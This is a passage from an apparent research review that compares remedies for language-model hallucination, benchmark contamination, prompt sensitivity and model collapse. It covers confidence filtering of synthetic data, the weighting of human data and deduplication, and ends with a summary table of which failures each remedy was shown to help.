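Faghih and colleagues count six of the seven models as improved because their accuracy rose. But those six also gave more false answers, and in five of them false answers increased far more than right ones. GPT-4o was the only model to lose accuracy, yet it benefited most when errors were penalized. These results illustrate the problem with accuracy that Kalai and colleagues describe.

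Self-paraphrasing may have helped some models retrieve knowledge they already had, but it mostly made them guess more often. The remedy was inspired by models changing their answers when a user reworded the question, and the results don't show whether it made the final answers more stable.

### Filtering synthetic data by confidence

A model's confidence can also determine what its successor learns. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that error grows exponentially over generations unless there is enough real data or some other safeguard. In their method, each model discards outputs in which it has low confidence. They prove that this alone can prevent collapse, even when all the training data are synthetic.

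A filter of this kind can remove only the errors in which the model has low confidence. Suppose a model writes 700 true statements and 300 false ones, and keeps those with a confidence of at least 0.9. If the model is well calibrated, no more than about 10% of the statements it keeps will be false. But if the model is overconfident, and 600 of the true statements and 200 of the false ones pass, 25% of the next training set will be false, only slightly less than the 30% before filtering.

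A confidence filter works only if the model is less confident in false statements than in true ones, and a model lacks this ability when it states falsehoods confidently. A higher threshold would correct for overconfidence that is the same for every statement, but no threshold works if true and false statements have the same confidence. Guo and Li's theorem predicts this for some false claims when memory is limited. The filter may also become less reliable over time, since overconfidence grew with each generation in Zhang's experiments on repeated training.

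Even a calibrated filter may remove rare truths along with falsehoods, because a model should have low confidence in a fact it has barely learned. The next training set would then be more accurate but less varied.

Other remedies for model collapse don't rely on the model's confidence. Developers can keep all the earlier data, and they can check the synthetic data externally. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies how such checks affect prediction error in a simple statistical model. Developers can also generate more synthetic text in each generation, which reduces random losses from sampling. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) derives how much text is needed, but shows that a large systematic error in the model speeds up collapse.

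He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, calculate how much weight to give new human data when each generation also uses data from the previous model. Their result is easiest to see when the task is to estimate an average from equal amounts of both. Let w be the weight on the human data, and measure squared error in units of the error from one batch of human data alone. Then:

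new error = w² + (1 − w)² × (1 + previous error)

The first term is the sampling error in the human data. The second combines the sampling error in the synthetic data with the error inherited from the previous model. Over many generations, the error settles at:

(w² + (1 − w)²) ÷ (1 − (1 − w)²)

Using only the new human data gives an error of 1, and weighting human and synthetic data equally gives 0.67. The best weight for human data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which also gives an error of 0.618. With no weight on human data, the error grows without limit. Mixing in new human data doesn't require judging which statements are true, so at least some forms of model collapse can be prevented without fixing the weakness behind confident falsehoods. However, developers need to know which data are synthetic and have a steady supply of new human data.

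### Removing duplicates

Developers often remove repeated text from training data, which limits memorisation. This could conflict with efforts to reduce hallucination, because facts that appeared several times may then appear only once.

Suppose a collection of a million statements contains 200,000 facts that appear once and another 200,000 that appear four times each. The singleton share is 20%. Removing the duplicates leaves 400,000 statements, all of them singletons, so the share rises to 100%.

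Removing copies doesn't remove any facts, so the chance that a new statement from real text is missing from the collection is still about 20%. The singleton share rises to 100%, but it estimates the missing mass only in a random sample, and a collection without duplicates is no longer random. Its rise therefore doesn't show that the minimum hallucination rate has gone from 20% to 100%.

The more realistic danger is that the model will remember the remaining facts less well, because in Wei and colleagues' experiments, fewer copies weakened recall as well as the advantage on leaked questions. Removing duplicates also removes the uneven repetition that lowered hallucination in some of Miao and Kearns's models. But developers may replace the duplicates with new text, which would supply some of the missing facts. Removing duplicates could therefore increase or decrease false statements, particularly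 if a model abstains when its recall is poor.

The conflict also depends on what counts as a duplicate. Deleting identical copies of a web page leaves other pages that state the same facts in different words, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that rewordings inflate test scores less than exact copies do. Developers might therefore avoid most of the conflict by removing exact copies, especially of test questions, and keeping independent accounts of the same fact.

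A direct test would be to train two models on the same amount of text, removing duplicates from the training text of only one. Researchers would then count false answers and abstentions separately, and compare scores on leaked and new questions.

### The remedies compared

In this table, "not measured" means that the results described so far don't cover that combination.

| Remedy | Hallucination | Contamination | Prompt sensitivity | Model collapse |
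|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a penalty for errors | Helped | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Abstaining when two answers disagree | Helped | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Rewarding calibration or abstention in training | Helped | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Training models to match stated distributions | Not measured | Not measured | Helped, for random numbers | Not measured |
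| Training for agreement across paraphrases | Not measured | Not measured | Helped, in guard models | Not measured |
| Self-paraphrasing | Harmed in six of seven models | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Filtering synthetic data by confidence | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Helped, in theory |
| Giving more weight to new human data | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Helped, in simple statistical models |
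| Fewer copies of each text | Not measured, but recall harmed | Helped | Helped, on some leaked questions | Not measured |

The view that each failure needs its own fix holds up well as practical advice. None of these remedies has reduced hallucination together with any of the other three failures. Only the last row shows two improvements. In that case, contamination was causing the prompt sensitivity, so a remedy for contamination reduced both. Better grading of reworded answers can also lower measured prompt sensitivity, but it doesn't change the model.

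The table is much weaker evidence that the causes are separate, because showing that would require results in which a remedy for one failure had no effect on another, and the table has none. Even if the causes are separate, developers can't safely test each remedy only on the failure it targets, because self-paraphrasing increased false answers and error penalties may increase the advantage from leaked questions.

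One of the gaps would be easy to fill. The *CalibraRL* experiments included versions of the same models trained with and without the confidence penalty, using the same data and settings. Researchers could ask both versions the same questions in several wordings and count how often the answers change, leaving out abstentions. If the version trained with the penalty gave fewer false answers and also changed its answers less often, miscalibration would be a much stronger candidate for a common cause.
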